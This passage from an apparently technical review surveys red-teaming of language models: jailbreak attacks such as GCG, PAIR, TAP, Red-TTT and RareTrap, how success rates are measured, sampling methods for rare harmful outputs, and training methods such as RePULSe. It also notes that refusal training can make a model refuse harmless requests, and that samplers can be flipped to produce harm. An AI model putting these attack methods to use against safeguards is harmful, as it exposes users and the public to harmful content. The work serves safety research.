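These methods keep the attacker model fixed, however many replies it receives. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrains the attacker after each round of attempts on a request. With 120 attempts per request on HarmBench, it obtained a harmful answer to 72.4% of requests, averaged over four target models and three kinds of attacker. The same attackers without retraining reached 55.9%. Results for individual combinations of target and attacker ranged from 44% to 95%. However, the training reward includes a classifier score that also helps decide whether an attack has succeeded, so some of the improvement could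 come from the attacker learning to exploit the classifier's errors.

### Why a success rate is not a probability

The 72.4% is the share of requests for which at least one of 120 attempts succeeded. The share of harmful answers among all the attempts could be far lower. The attackers in this experiment succeeded on about 8.5% of requests with a single attempt. If every attempt on every request had that chance of success, at least one of 120 attempts would succeed on nearly every request. The attackers without retraining reached only 55.9%, so attempts must succeed fairly often on some requests and almost never on others.

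An invented example shows how far the two measures can differ. A tester tries 100 harmful requests on each of two models, 392 times per request. Model A gives a harmful answer to each request 1% of the time. Model B gives a harmful answer to ten of the requests half the time and never to the other ninety.

| | Average probability of a harmful answer | Success rate with 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|
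| Model A | 1% | 98% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% |

The number 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that an attack that varies the decoding settings had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. They generated 392 answers per request for the first attack and picked the one that looked most harmful, but generated only one answer per request for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

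They repeated part of the experiment on the Llama 2 chat models at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the output is. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed around 20% at all but the highest temperatures. With 49 answers, it rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made a harmful answer less likely for many requests, but for others it raised the probability from practically zero to slightly above zero. Even a small probability per answer gives a much larger chance of at least one harmful answer in 49.

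Sampling many answers to a plain request can also work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature for each of 160 unaltered requests, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier survey, using a somewhat different judge, had reported 88% on this model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The choice of requests may explain part of the high figure, since some of the supposedly harmful ones ask only for things like tips on using adult dating apps.

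### Dividing computation between prompts and answers

A tester with a fixed amount of computation can use it to search for better prompts or to generate more answers. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, using five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. One step of GCG takes about as much computation as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens, but GCG normally generates only one answer, at the end. Taking fewer steps and generating 100 to 200 answers matched the usual results with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

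The next table compares their results for Llama 3.1 8B. In the cost column, each GCG step counts as 92 answers. Their own "varied opening" objective is to find a suffix that makes the first token of the answer as unpredictable as possible.

| Prompt | Answers drawn | Approximate total cost, in answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request as written | 50 | 50 | 46% |
| Request as written | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65% |
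| 5 GCG steps, compliant opening | 50 | 510 | 46% |
| 5 GCG steps, varied opening | 50 | 510 | 64% |
| 250 GCG steps, compliant opening | 50 | 23,050 | 79% |
| 250 GCG steps, varied opening | 50 | 23,050 | 84% |

Five search steps towards a compliant opening did no better than sampling answers to the plain request. Five steps with the other objective did as well as 1,000 plain draws and used about half the computation. The long searches got flagged answers to requests for which 1,000 plain draws got none, but they used 23 times as much computation. Plain sampling might have done as well with that much computation, since Angell and colleagues got a flagged answer from a Llama-3.1-8B model to 74.0% of a different set of requests, using 10,000 draws per request.

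Beyer and colleagues also found that searching with GCG made refusals rarer but did not make the compliant answers more harmful. Of the five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR found consistently better prompts as they ran. Much of the other three attacks' success apparently came from the number of attempts.

The number of attempts also changed which model looked safer. After 250 steps of GCG with the usual objective and with one attempt per request, Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful answer to 20% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 37%. With 50 attempts per request, the figures were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

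Beyer and colleagues used plain sampling throughout. No published experiment appears to compare sequential Monte Carlo directly with a prompt-search attack. The two could be combined by using sequential Monte Carlo instead of plain sampling for each prompt that an attack proposes. A learned twist would then have to work on prompts it was not trained on.

Kapoor and colleagues tried a simpler combination, using harmful reachability instead of a judge's score to decide which prompts TAP should keep. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 73.3% of 120 runs found at least one working prompt, compared with 64.2% when using the judge's score. On Mistral, reachability did slightly worse, with 62.5% against 65.8%. When they also used reachability to choose the final prompt, success on the DeepSeek model fell to 31.7%, so a high probability of a bad opening doesn't guarantee a fully harmful answer. The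 two kinds of search found partly different jailbreaks, and at least one of them succeeded in 81.7% of the paired runs on that model. But running both takes twice as many searches, and a second search with the judge would probably have found some new jailbreaks too.

### Importance sampling over prompts

A search for bad prompts can also yield a probability if the tester draws prompts from a known distribution and weights them. Wu and Hilton did this for models that always write their most likely next token. If p(u) is the original distribution of prompts and q(u) one that favours prompts leading to a chosen token, then:

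P(token) = E_q[ p(u)/q(u) · hit(u) ]

where hit(u) is 1 if the prompt leads to the token and 0 otherwise. This is the earlier importance-sampling formula with prompts in place of completions.

They built q in two ways. One treats each position in the prompt separately and favours tokens that, according to the model's gradients, raise its score for the chosen token. The other considers the prompt as a whole:

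q(u) ∝ p(u) · exp(s(u)/T)

Here s(u) is the model's score for the chosen token and T sets how strongly that score counts, so this is the exponentiated-score target with β = 1/T. To sample from it, they adapted GCG, an attack that normally searches for one good prompt. They use gradients to propose a token swap, then accept or reject it with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, so that the prompts eventually follow q.

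The tests used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each combination of model and prompt type, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion random prompts, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model. Both forms of importance sampling beat the methods that extrapolate from the model's activations. The form that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models, while the form that considers the whole prompt worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

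Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method can serve as an importance sampler if its p/q ratios can be computed. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate means finding prompts that cause the bad output and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. They therefore remain interested in activation methods, which are less accurate but need no examples. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers.

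*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the same work, says that twisted sequential Monte Carlo might have done better than the two samplers the researchers used, but they did not try it.

### Sequential Monte Carlo over prompts

*RareTrap* runs sequential Monte Carlo over prompts and needs only the text of the answers. Discrete prompts are hard to change by small amounts, so it works with lists of numbers that a fixed rule turns into prompts:

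1. Draw 1,000 lists of 200 random numbers. Convert each list into a 40-token prompt, using the numerical representations of tokens in an openly available model.
2. Send the prompts to the target model and score the answers.
3. Keep the tenth of the lists with the highest scores, and set a threshold at the lowest score among them.
4. Make small random changes to the surviving lists and query the target again. Keep a change only if the new answer still passes the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 lists again.
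5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until at least a tenth of the answers show the full behaviour.

Each completed threshold contributes a factor of 0.1 to the estimate, and the last factor is the share of answers that show the full behaviour. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the behaviour was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last set of answers reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. This took 3,700 queries. Plain sampling with the same number of queries would have produced about one such answer on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 queries.

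The study also covered ten open-weight models. With prompts from the same source, the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. In 16 of 40 tests on these models, the behaviour was so common that 200 plain draws were enough. For four of the other settings, the researchers compared the average of five runs with plain sampling, and the two agreed each time. They had no such check for the much lower probabilities the method could in principle reach.

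These probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate was 54.5% with prompts built from its own token representations and 0.93% with prompts built from those of a small Qwen model. The researchers warn against reading any of the figures as rates in deployment. The other behaviour they tested was extreme repetition, so they have not yet shown that the method can find harmful content. That would require a graded harm score that gives related scores to prompts close to each other. Claude's safety filter already blocked 73% of the initial prompts, and the search moved towards those that got through.

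### Access to the model

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo needs more access to the model than most prompt attacks do. The twist-induced proposal needs the base model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, and the twist in the toxic-story experiments also needed the model's hidden states.

| Method | What it varies | What guides it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | The answer | Learned twist | Token probabilities, usually hidden states |
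| Harmful reachability | Likely branches of the answer | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| GCG | Tokens added to the request | Probability of a chosen opening | Weights |
| Wu and Hilton's samplers | Tokens of a random prompt | Score of one output token | Weights |
| PAIR, TAP and Red-TTT | The wording of the prompt | Harm score of the reply | Text only |
| *RareTrap* | Numbers that determine the prompt | Length or repetition of the reply | Text only |

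A simpler form of sequential Monte Carlo doesn't need token probabilities. If the base model generates every token, its probabilities cancel in the weights, so the sampler only has to score unfinished answers and have the model continue them. But this form can't use the twist-induced proposal, which was responsible for most of the improvement on toxic stories. It also has to supply the beginning of an answer, which some chat services don't allow.

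These requirements matter little to a developer, who can inspect the model and run both kinds of test. Outside testers of a closed model can often only exchange text with it, so they are limited to prompt search, plain sampling and methods like *RareTrap*. Most malicious users have the same limited access, so text-only attacks are also the more realistic test of what they could achieve.

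## Training a model against the outputs that are found

A developer who finds rare harmful outputs usually wants to train the model to stop producing them. Samples from the target distribution are the right data for this, because averaging over them gives the change to the model that lowers the probability of harm fastest.

Training changes the model, so write it as p_θ, where θ stands for its parameters. The normalising constant Z now depends on θ as well, and the gradient of its logarithm is:

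∇ log Z = (1/Z) · Σ φ(x) · ∇p_θ(x)

= Σ [p_θ(x) · φ(x) / Z] · ∇ log p_θ(x)

= E_σ[∇ log p_θ(x)]

The second line uses the identity ∇p_θ = p_θ · ∇ log p_θ, and the expression in square brackets is the target distribution σ. With a yes-or-no potential, Z is the probability of harm, so a step against this gradient lowers that probability. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity for correct answers to problems, where the aim is to raise the probability.

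Harmful text from another source is a poor substitute for the outputs that are found. Training against a prompted model's answers, for example, would mostly lower the probability of texts that the unprompted model hardly ever writes, so it would reduce the real harm only if the change carried over to other texts.

### Why ordinary training runs out of signal

Reinforcement learning that subtracts one point of reward for each harmful output lowers Z, not log Z. The gradient of Z is:

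∇Z = Z · E_σ[∇ log p_θ(x)]

This gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of log Z but is Z times as large, so when harm occurs once in 100,000 outputs, it is 100,000 times smaller. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when a model gives nearly all its probability to one kind of outcome, the gradient of its average reward is at most proportional to the probability left for the others. The paper is about training models to give up safely on problems they cannot solve, where ordinary reinforcement learning could produce a model that always gave up.

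Their remedy is to maximise a weighted sum of log P(success) and log P(no error). This keeps the gradient large when a model nearly always fails or gives up, but it doesn't help when errors are rare, because log(1 − Z) is almost the same as −Z when Z is small. To keep a strong signal against rare harm, a trainer has to minimise log Z itself. A fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million then counts as much as a fall from 10% to 1%. But log Z has no lower limit, so the trainer also needs a way to keep training from making harm ever rarer at the expense of everything else.

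A trainer who takes the logarithm still has to find harmful samples. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* averages the gradient over the successful outputs in a batch and makes no update for a problem with no successful outputs. If a trainer applied it to harm that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, using batches of 512, about one batch in 196 would contain a harmful output, and a single harmful output would usually determine that batch's whole update. Once training had made the harm ten times rarer, only about one batch in 1,950 would contain one.

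### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues presented a way around this at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to write low-reward outputs and trains the main model to avoid them. The main model's parameters move in the direction:

E_p[(r(x) − b) · ∇ log p_θ(x)] − α · E_σ[∇ log p_θ(x)]

Here r is the score from a reward model and b is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes better-than-average answers more likely. The second term, weighted by α, lowers log Z. Together they raise the average reward minus α · log Z.

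Each training step works like this:

1. For each prompt, draw a few answers from the second model, which serves as the proposal.
2. Score the answers and use them to update the proposal by contrastive twist learning.
3. Weight the same answers by p_θ·φ/q, so that they approximate the target.
4. Draw a few answers from the main model and score them.
5. Update the main model with both sets of answers.

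The proposal is a complete language model that can start as a copy of the main one. Zhao and colleagues define its twist as the ratio of the two models' next-token probabilities, so generating text requires only the proposal. They do not resample partial texts, so their method is importance sampling with a learned proposal, not full sequential Monte Carlo. They drew only four or five answers per prompt, which is too few for the weights to correct much, so the main model trains against roughly what the proposal writes.

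The potential was exp(−β·r), where r is the reward. Values of β between 5 and 30 generally worked best, with smaller values for a reward model whose scores had a wider range. For every point of reward an output loses, its weight grows about 150-fold at β = 5 and about 10¹³-fold at β = 30. The target distribution therefore puts most of its weight on the worst texts that the model has some chance of writing, and little on typical harmful outputs.

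Zhao and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the low-reward samples as well, but the main model quickly learned to write bad answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the probability of every answer that scores above its group's average, so when the whole group is bad, it rewards the less bad answers. Lowering the probability of all the low-reward samples worked better.

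### Results on small models

In a toy experiment, DistilGPT2, a small general-purpose model, continued "This man is a" with two tokens. A toxicity classifier provided the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly. Standard reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first, then barely lowered it further. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and ended with a far lower probability and nearly the same average reward.

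They then used two chat models and 20,000 prompts, a mixture of adversarial and ordinary ones.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| A bad output | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
| Answers per batch | 5 to each of 50 prompts | 4 to each of 20 prompts |
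| Test answers per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Training time per seed | About 2 GPU hours | About 16 GPU hours |

The comparison included PPO and REINFORCE, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and two methods that emphasise bad outputs without a learned proposal. One was REINFORCE with an extra penalty that grows exponentially as the reward falls. The other was RePULSe with samples drawn from the main model instead of the proposal.

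In theory, that last version needs no second model, because in expectation it is the same as subtracting (α/Z)·φ from the reward. With a threshold potential, α = 0.1 and a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, each harmful output would reduce the reward by 10,000 points. But the penalty applies only when the main model writes such an output, so it would be absent from most batches.

RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per update because it draws two sets of answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave every method the same total number of samples, so the main model got half as many updates under RePULSe. They measured average performance by the return, which is the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. Where bad outputs were least common, RePULSe gave both models a better combination of return and bad-output probability than the other methods did. Its advantage was larger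 when all methods made the same number of updates.

Zhao and colleagues also reported the average return of the worst 0.01% of answers for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one. They chose those shares to match the reward thresholds, so these bad outputs probably made up about 1 in 10,000 answers from the smaller model and 3 in 1,000 from the larger one. At these rates, the test would find about five bad outputs per trained copy of the smaller model and 30 per copy of the larger one. It couldn't have detected a drop to one in a million, the kind of failure rate they cite to motivate the method.

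The test also favoured RePULSe in one respect. Zhao and colleagues chose a strong penalty for departing from the original model, so that training would nearly finish on their limited hardware. Extra updates then help little, so a method loses little by making half as many. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat methods trained for the same number of passes over the prompts, but it was far behind those trained for twice as many. Zhao and colleagues expect it to catch up with enough training, as it did in the toy experiment.

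### The attack test

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models with GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search. They picked ten harmful prompts that were not used in training, searched for a ten-token suffix for each over 250 steps, and drew 1,000 answers to each attacked prompt. An attack succeeded if any of the 1,000 answers scored below the reward threshold. This is a demanding standard, because a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a bad answer on each draw would fail 63% of the time.

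RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, though on the larger model mainly at higher values of α. With only ten prompts, each success changes a model's rate by ten percentage points, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The main model never trained on these suffixes, but lowering the probability of harmful answers to readable prompts may have also made the suffixes less likely to elicit such answers.

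### Training on harmful prompts and refusals

The more common approach is to collect prompts that elicit harmful outputs and train the model to refuse them. This requires no harmful answers as training data, because raising the probability of a refusal lowers the total probability of all other answers. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the variety of the prompts matters.

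They trained a small attacker model, GPT-2, to write prompts with probability proportional to:

R(u) = p_ref(u)^b · exp(a · average of log P(toxic | u, x))

The average is over the tested model's answers x to prompt u, p_ref is the original GPT-2, and a and b set how strongly toxicity and natural wording count. The reward resembles the joint target over prompts and answers in the previous section, except that it averages logarithms. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt have a toxicity probability of 0.99 and half 0.001. The ordinary average is about 0.5, but with a = 1 this prompt gets a toxicity factor of only 0.03. The reward therefore favours prompts that reliably produce harmful answers, and an ordinary prompt with one harmful answer in 100,000 would get a toxicity factor close to zero.

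The first stage of training used GFlowNet fine-tuning to match this distribution. On safety-trained models it rarely found prompts that worked, probably because so few prompts received a high reward. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the best prompts saved from the first. For one of the tested models, the second stage took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first. On Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, the second stage raised the share of prompts that drew a toxic answer from 11.6% to 85.2%. REINFORCE reached 98.5%, but its prompts were nearly identical to one another.

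For the safety test, they took 1,024 prompts from each of six attack methods, had Gemma-2b-it write refusals to them, and fine-tuned six copies of the model, one per method. They then ran the attacks on all six copies.

| Copy trained on prompts from | Toxic answers to first-stage prompts | Toxic answers to two-stage prompts |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| First stage only | 11.1% | 88.1% |
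| Both stages | 0.7% | 3.8% |

The remaining three copies gave toxic answers to between 82% and 92% of the two-stage prompts. The REINFORCE result is the best evidence that variety matters, because nearly all of its prompts had drawn toxic answers from the original model, yet training on them gave almost no protection against other prompts. The first-stage result is harder to interpret. Only about 120 of those 1,024 prompts would have drawn a toxic answer, so training the model to refuse the rest taught it little.

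The 3.8% was measured on attacks by the same attacker that supplied the training prompts, so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and a model could keep its scores while refusing harmless requests more often.

Training a model to refuse is also the wrong fix for many rare harms. If a model writes a toxic story once in 100,000 attempts after "Once upon a time", the developer wants a normal story, not a refusal. RePULSe suits this case because it lowers the probability of the bad continuations and otherwise trains on the ordinary reward. The two approaches can also be combined, since Zhao and colleagues point out that their proposal can find harmful answers to prompts that an attack has discovered. Sampled harmful answers could also serve as the rejected responses in preference pairs,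 a common kind of training data that probably lacks rare failures.

### A moving target

Training the main model changes the distribution that the proposal is supposed to match. RePULSe therefore updates the proposal once per step and computes the importance weights with the current model. In limited tests, training the proposal to match the original model's harmful outputs worked worse, presumably because the proposal kept finding text that the main model had already become unlikely to produce.

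The harder problem may be the start of the proposal's training. A well-trained model rarely writes anything harmful, so a proposal that starts as a copy of it has few harmful outputs to learn from. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem for better-trained models and leave methods of exploration to future work.

### Harm that the sampler never finds

In the four-completion example, if a sampler produces only crude abuse, training on its outputs could at best remove crude abuse. Z would fall from 0.0001 to 0.00001 but no further, because the elaborate abuse would remain. This is why Zhao and colleagues train the proposal with forward KL, which penalizes omissions.

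Training depends more on the proposal covering the different kinds of harmful output than on its sampling them in exact proportion. As crude abuse becomes rarer, elaborate abuse makes up more of the target. The proposal will shift to elaborate abuse in time if it already gives it a reasonable probability, but not if it never produces any. Zhao and colleagues found that a proposal could get stuck when trained with DPG, which had done well on exact samples. If all the draws for a prompt were the same text, DPG made that text still more likely. Contrastive twist learning makes no update in that case, and it gave a better trade-off on the chat models.

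*Active Attacks* (2025) builds on the work of Lee and colleagues and describes a stronger remedy for prompt search. The method periodically trains the tested model to resist the prompts found so far, so that they no longer earn a reward, and then restarts the attacker from its original weights. The attacker then has to find different prompts, without any bias learned in the previous round. A trainer could restart RePULSe's proposal in the same way, but would have to train it from the beginning each time.

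### Harm that the scorer misses

Making flagged outputs less likely makes other outputs more likely. This direct effect is small. If the model spreads the probability of a one-in-100,000 harm over all other outputs in proportion to their previous probabilities, each becomes only 0.001% more likely. The greater danger is that training gradually selects harmful phrasings that the scorer doesn't flag.

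The toy experiment gives some reassurance that training didn't just shift the model to bad outputs the reward misses, because the word list that measured bad outputs was separate from the classifier that supplied the reward. The chat experiments used the same reward model for training and measurement, so they can't rule out a shift to harmful outputs that the reward model scores highly. Harm could also appear after the 20-token limit, since neither training nor testing scored anything past it. When asked how to steal a friend's car, the trained SmolLM model called it a fascinating question and added "I don't have personal experiences or emotions, but", where the answer was cut off. The larger model, with a 100-token limit, refused outright.

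To check for this, people or a different scorer could judge fresh samples from a sampler trained on the final model. Judging samples from the proposal used during training would be a weak check, because that proposal learned from the same scorer as the main model.

### The cost to other answers

Training a model to make harmful text less likely can also make harmless text less likely. Suppose that the four-completion model has one adjustable score per completion and is trained with one small step to lower log Z. The probability of elaborate abuse falls, but the probability of the mild insult falls almost as fast in relative terms, even though its potential is zero. The harmless story already had 99% of the probability and gains more, with 98% of the gain coming from the insult. If the insult had been another harmless story, training would have reduced variety for no benefit. The effect is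 strong here because one text has almost all the probability. A real network shares parameters between texts, so its behaviour is harder to predict.

RePULSe limits such damage with the ordinary reward, the penalty for departing from the original model and a small α. The best α was usually between 0.1 and 0.2, and higher values lowered the average return too much. Without the penalty, the toy model ended up writing "member member", which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to a quirk of the toxicity classifier. With a strong penalty, it wrote more varied phrases, such as "world leader" and "college professor".

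The policy with the highest return only reweights the original model, so it still gives bad outputs some probability. Any model that gives them less must have a lower return, so some loss of return is unavoidable once training is nearly complete. RePULSe can achieve the same reduction in bad outputs with a smaller loss, but the developer still has to decide how much average quality to give up.

### Misuse

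People who want harmful text can also use a method for sampling it. Zhao and colleagues (2024) call such work a double-edged sword, because "a single sign change" turns a sampler for harmless text into one for harmful text. In the exponentiated potential, this is the sign of β. They worry mainly about malicious users who have a model's weights. They published because they expect the benefits, including better steering, more efficient red-teaming and estimates of rare behaviour, to outweigh the misuse.

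The concern is more concrete with RePULSe because it trains a proposal model to be harmful. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable proposal could do serious damage if someone released, stole or leaked it. But they say that their own models are too small for that, that the proposal tends to become less harmful as the main model improves, and that ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed would achieve much the same.

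That last reply is a convincing argument for publishing the method. An attacker with the weights wants harmful text and has no reason to care whether it matches what the original model would have written, so faithful sampling adds work for little benefit. But the reply doesn't justify releasing a particular trained proposal, which a developer would have to guard as carefully as the main model's weights.

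Attack prompts are easier to misuse because they work without access to weights. Lee and colleagues trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat and tried its prompts on GPT-4o, which gave harmful answers to 65% of them. The researchers acknowledge that others could use their method to attack commercial models at scale, and suggest filtering the answers with the toxicity classifier they used to train the attacker.
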